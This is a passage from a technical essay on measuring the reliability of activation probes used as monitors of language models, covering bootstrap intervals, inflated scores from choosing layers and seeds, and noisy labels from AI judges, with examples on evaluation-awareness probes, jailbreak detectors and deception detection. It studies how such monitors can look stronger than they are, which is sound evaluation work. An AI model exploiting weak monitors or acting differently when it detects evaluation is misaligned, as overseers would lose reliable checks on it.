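2. Draw as many units as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Keep all the rows of each unit together, with both probes' outputs.
3. Calculate both probes' scores on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

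*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used this method on a language model's forecasts, keeping the five forecasts for each question together. Training the model with a log-score reward lowered its Brier score by 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.030). The method also works for AUROC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate.

For simple averages, a formula based on the differences between paired losses gives nearly the same answer. Suppose probes A and B are both wrong on 6 of their 100 cases, A alone is wrong on 4 more, and B alone on 2 more:

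| Score | B minus A | 95% interval | Cases needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2.0 points | −2.8 to +6.8 | 570 |
| Brier score | −0.022 | −0.062 to +0.019 | 350 |
| Log loss | +0.016 | −0.19 to +0.22 | 16,000 |
| Log loss after recalibration | −0.046 | −0.16 to +0.06 | 570 |

The last column assumes that the average difference and its spread stay the same as the test set grows. A hundred cases are too few to establish which probe is better on any of these scores. Raw log loss needs by far the most data because A's lead is small and B's few confident mistakes cause most of the variation.

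Rare events make comparisons harder still. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large over 10,000 cases. The Brier score and log loss favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occur. If the higher forecast is exactly right, there is only about a one in five chance of more than 12 events.

The bootstrap can't make up for having few sources. Resampling Qiu's problems by template raised coverage from 51% to 85%, still short of 95%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula typically gives error bars that are much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred cases. If a probe makes no mistakes on 50 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true error rate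 could easily be 5%.

### Choosing by the reported score

Researchers often try many layers, training sets and random seeds, then report the best result. Suppose 80 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.02. The highest measured AUROC will be about 0.80 on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors.

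Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes for evaluation awareness, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. They used one test dataset to set the threshold and to pick, for each training set, the layer with the highest AUROC. The AUROCs they reported for the six selected probes, from 0.642 to 0.829, come from that same dataset, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The preferred probe's AUROC of 0.816 was the highest across 80 layers, but the random directions used for comparison, which scored 0.517, came from the layer already chosen. A fairer baseline would also pick the best of the 80 layers for the random directions. Selection is still unlikely to explain the whole result, because the probe also did well on several other datasets with the threshold unchanged.

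The choice of seed can matter as much as the choice of layer. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the jailbreak detector MTK with 50 seeds per model. The seed in MTK's public release ranked first by mean AUROC for three models and second for the fourth, whereas a randomly chosen seed would have a 1 in 50 chance of ranking first for any given model. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why the developers chose these seeds, but the released results are near the top of what the method produces. On Mistral, MTK caught every attack in one family with the released seed, compared with 30% with the median seed.

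Kramár and colleagues trained each type of Gemini probe with 100 seeds and chose one by its loss on validation data. Averaged over ten types, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 compared with the median seed. If they had chosen by test loss, the reduction would have appeared to be 0.021. Some of the extra 0.013 could be real, because the validation data deliberately differed from the test data and choosing by validation loss may have missed seeds that were truly better, but we can't tell from the test data how much of it is luck.

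Selection can also hide a failure to generalise. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles of writing. The average gap in AUROC was 0.095 when the best layer was chosen separately for each style, but 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook text, as it would have to be if the other styles were unknown in advance.

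A separate test set removes this inflation if the researchers choose the layer, seed and threshold before they look at it and don't change them afterwards. It doesn't correct for wrong labels, a small number of sources, or differences between the test cases and real use.

When there is too little data to set some aside, nested cross-validation is an alternative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) split its data into five parts. To score each part, it chose the penalty on large weights by cross-validation within the other four, then refitted the probe on those four. A handful of positive examples may be too few even for this. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one positive example and used fixed settings for their main results, so they needed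 no positives for validation.

### Wrong labels

More data doesn't remove errors in the labels. Suppose 2% of labels, chosen at random, are flipped. A probe that always knows whether the property is present can then predict the recorded label with a probability of only 0.98. The best attainable log loss is

−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.098 nats

A probe that is certain and right about the property does worse than one that allows for the flips:

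| Probability given to the true answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0.999 | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0200 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 0.0200 | infinite |

Flipped labels can do even more damage to measured detection at a low false-positive rate. On balanced data, a probe that ranks every real case above every harmless one still gets an AUROC of 0.98. But 2% of the cases recorded as harmless are real and get high scores. To keep false alarms to 1%, the threshold has to exclude about half of them, along with half of the correctly labelled real cases, so measured detection falls to 49%. If only 1% of cases have the property, about two thirds of the recorded positives are actually harmless, and a perfect detector appears to miss them.

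Many probe datasets take their labels from AI judges, whose mistakes are unlikely to be random. If a judge and a probe both label harmless text as dangerous because it uses technical vocabulary, their shared error raises the probe's score. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that its AI judge agreed with people on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to questions about common misconceptions, but notes that this doesn't establish the judge's accuracy on the longer texts in the study. The paper describes its AUROCs as measures of agreement with the automatic labels. Agreement can be much lower. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

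People can check a random sample of a judge's labels to estimate its error rates. If it recognises a share a of real cases and correctly clears a share b of harmless ones, the corrected base rate is

π = (share labelled positive + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.98 and a judge labels 2.96% of responses as deceptive, the implied true rate is 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this kind of correction and adds a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, small errors in the correction can make the worse one appear better.

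Weather forecasters have a similar problem with faulty measurements. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) describes a class of scores, proposed by Ferro in 2017, that correct for such errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) used them when two records of past weather disagreed, treating each in turn as the truth. For labels that flip at random with a known probability ε, the corrected loss for a recorded label y is

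[(1 − ε)S(p, y) − εS(p, 1 − y)]/(1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss against the true label. If 2% of labels are flipped, a probe that is always certain and right has an expected corrected Brier score of 0. The correction fails for log loss if the probe outputs 0 or 1, because one of the correction's two terms is then infinite.

The correction also needs a trustworthy estimate of ε, which may be unavailable for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, nobody can measure how often a judge of deception is wrong.
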